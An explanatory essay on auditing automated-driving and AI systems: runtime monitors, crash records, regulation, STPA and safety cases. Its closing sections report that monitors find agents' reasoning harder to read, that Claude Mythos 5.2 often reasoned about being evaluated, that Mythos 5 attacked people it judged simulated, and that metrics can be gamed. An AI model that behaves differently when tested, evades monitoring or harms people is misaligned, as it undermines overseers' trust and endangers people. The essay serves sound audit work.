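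False alarms are the main obstacle to using SPARQ. Chakraborty and colleagues report an overall false-positive rate of 8.1 per cent, and SPARQ can run 42 times a second. If the errors were independent, it would raise more than three false alarms a second. In practice the errors would cluster, because driving conditions change little from one moment to the next, but a car that changed its plan at every alarm would still be unpleasant for passengers and perhaps dangerous for vehicles behind it.

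SPARQ might not have helped in Tempe either. To grade the training plans, Chakraborty and colleagues assumed that vehicles stay in their lanes and that pedestrians continue at a constant velocity. A monitor that received Uber's label "vehicle" could therefore have made the same wrong forecast that Uber's planner relied on. Chakraborty and colleagues also graded plans with the same ranked rules that their planner uses, so an error in the rules would affect both the plans and their grades. An auditor should check which assumptions any monitor shares with the component it checks.

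*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a simple geometric method that finds obstacles in lidar data without classifying them, and whose limits engineers can work out in advance. If it finds an obstacle on a possible collision course that the main system has not detected, the car brakes. On 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data, the method at first seemed to miss 163 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. Bansal and colleagues inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object and 10 to obstacles that the method had found but split into pieces. That left no real misses, though they were judging their own method. Because most of the apparent misses came from the labels, an audit also has to check its list of hazards.

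In simulation, Bansal and colleagues hid a stationary vehicle from the main system. At speeds up to 17.7 m/s (40 mph), the car avoided it as reliably as one that braked from the start. Above that speed, avoidance is no longer guaranteed because the lidar method may not detect the obstacle early enough for the car to stop.

Perception Simplex only addresses missed hazards. Once the main system detects the obstacle, the extra layer releases the brakes, even if a collision follows. Bansal and colleagues defend this with the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving or stopping in front of other traffic, and the extra layer is too simple to tell. They list the Tempe crash among those that motivated the design, but Uber's software had the pedestrian in its list of objects from the first lidar detection onwards, so the extra layer would probably not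 have found a missed obstacle. The corridor monitor that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2026 comes closer to handling such cases, because it can order a stop whether or not the main system has detected the obstacle.

### What people outside the company can check

The NTSB's file on Tempe is still the most detailed public record of a discarded signal. Uber gave the investigators a summary of its data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators used these to build a timed table of labels and forecasts. The table lists the winning label at each moment without a score, so an auditor can't tell whether "pedestrian" narrowly lost to "bicycle" or scored far below it. The investigators also note that the forecasts depended on many factors beyond those in the table. The NTSB produces such files only for the few accidents it chooses to investigate.

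Routine reporting covers more events in much less detail. Under an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and has since amended, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving. They can ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential, and some, including Tesla, have had their crash descriptions withheld. Because the order covers only crashes, it misses most discarded signals, including cases where a robotaxi stops for a school bus and then drives past it without hitting anyone. The public learned about the school bus incidents from police citations, bus cameras, recall filings and, later, NHTSA's recall query.

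Outside reviewers of language models often depend on what the developer gives them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Such a review can test whether a company's reasoning is coherent, but the reviewers would need the logs to find a signal that the company had overlooked.

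The EU's AI Act will oblige some companies to keep such logs. Its Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks, and other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. In 2026, lawmakers postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

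Annex III includes software that triages emergency patients, so the rules would cover a hospital's version of the models that left hazards out of their advice. It does not list general-purpose chatbots, and self-driving cars come under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles. The Act also doesn't require a score at every hand-off, so a company could probably comply even if nobody could tell from its log where a warning was lost. Six months is not always long enough either, since eight months passed between OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account and the attack.

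### Finding the weak points before an accident

Logs only contain failures that have already happened. To find others, engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including operators and managers, that give commands and receive feedback. Finally, they ask how each command could be unsafe in any of four ways. The robotaxi failures include an example of each.

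| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | Uber's software never ordered hard braking |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | Cruise's car pulled over with a person underneath |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Uber's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Waymo's car stopped for a school bus, then left |

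STPA suits discarded signals because it covers accidents in which no component fails. An analyst who asked what could end a stop for a school bus too soon might have found the rule about making way for priority vehicles. But STPA gives no probabilities, so analysts can't use it to judge whether a fix's benefit outweighs the false alarms it causes. They also need to know the software well enough to think of the right causes.

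ISO 21448, a standard for automated vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, as in the Tempe crash, where the software reported no fault. Koopman led the drafting of another such standard, UL 4600, first published in 2020. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

A safety case helps readers spot a gap between detection and action if they look for one. The claim that a robotaxi is safe around school buses needs evidence that it detects the bus, stops, stays stopped and handles a wrong answer from a remote worker. A detection rate of 99.9 per cent is evidence only that it detects the bus. But the developer writes the safety case, which can be convincing on paper even if it leaves out the rule that matters.

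### Limits of an audit

Some signals, such as a model's activations, leave no record. Qwen 2.5 7B produces 3,584 activations per token in each of its 28 layers, or about 200 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. Storing them for a million conversations of 1,000 tokens would take about 200 terabytes. Operators can instead keep the text and the exact model version, and recompute the activations when they need them. An auditor could then run the causal tests on the few cases that matter.

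Keeping the full text of conversations raises a privacy problem, because the text is the most sensitive part of the record. A company could delete the text after a month and keep the identifiers, scores and verdicts for years. An auditor could then still count how many signals stopped at each stage, but could no longer replay a flagged message or check whether it was dangerous. Keeping the full text only for flagged conversations would be a reasonable compromise for finding discarded signals, but it would not help find missed ones, because those conversations were never flagged.

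Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable source. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than expected. If an agent's log never mentions a hazard, that is therefore weaker evidence that the agent missed it than it would have been a year or two earlier.

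Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which particularly undermines audits that insert hazards. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would give an auditor only about 40 runs without this reasoning to compare with the rest.

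A model that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, which would make the audit too optimistic. But Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it reasoned that they were simulated, so suspicion can also make a model more reckless, and the direction of the bias is unclear. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema points out that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. Replays of real conversations should arouse less suspicion than invented ones, but an altered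 replay may still contain signs that it is a test.

People also tune systems to do well on tests, and the response rate after detection is especially easy to improve without making anyone safer. In the earlier example, a system met 1,000 hazards, registered 950 and responded to 850, a rate of 89 per cent. If its developers raised the detector's threshold so that the 100 discarded hazards no longer registered, the rate would rise to 100 per cent, but the same 150 hazards would still get no response. An auditor who reports this rate should always also report the share of all hazards that got a response.

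A fixed set of test hazards has a similar weakness, because a team that knows the set can write a rule for each case. The remedy is to keep some hazards secret and replace them regularly, which works best if someone outside the team holds them. That person also needs matching harmless cases, or the team could pass by making the system stop for everything.
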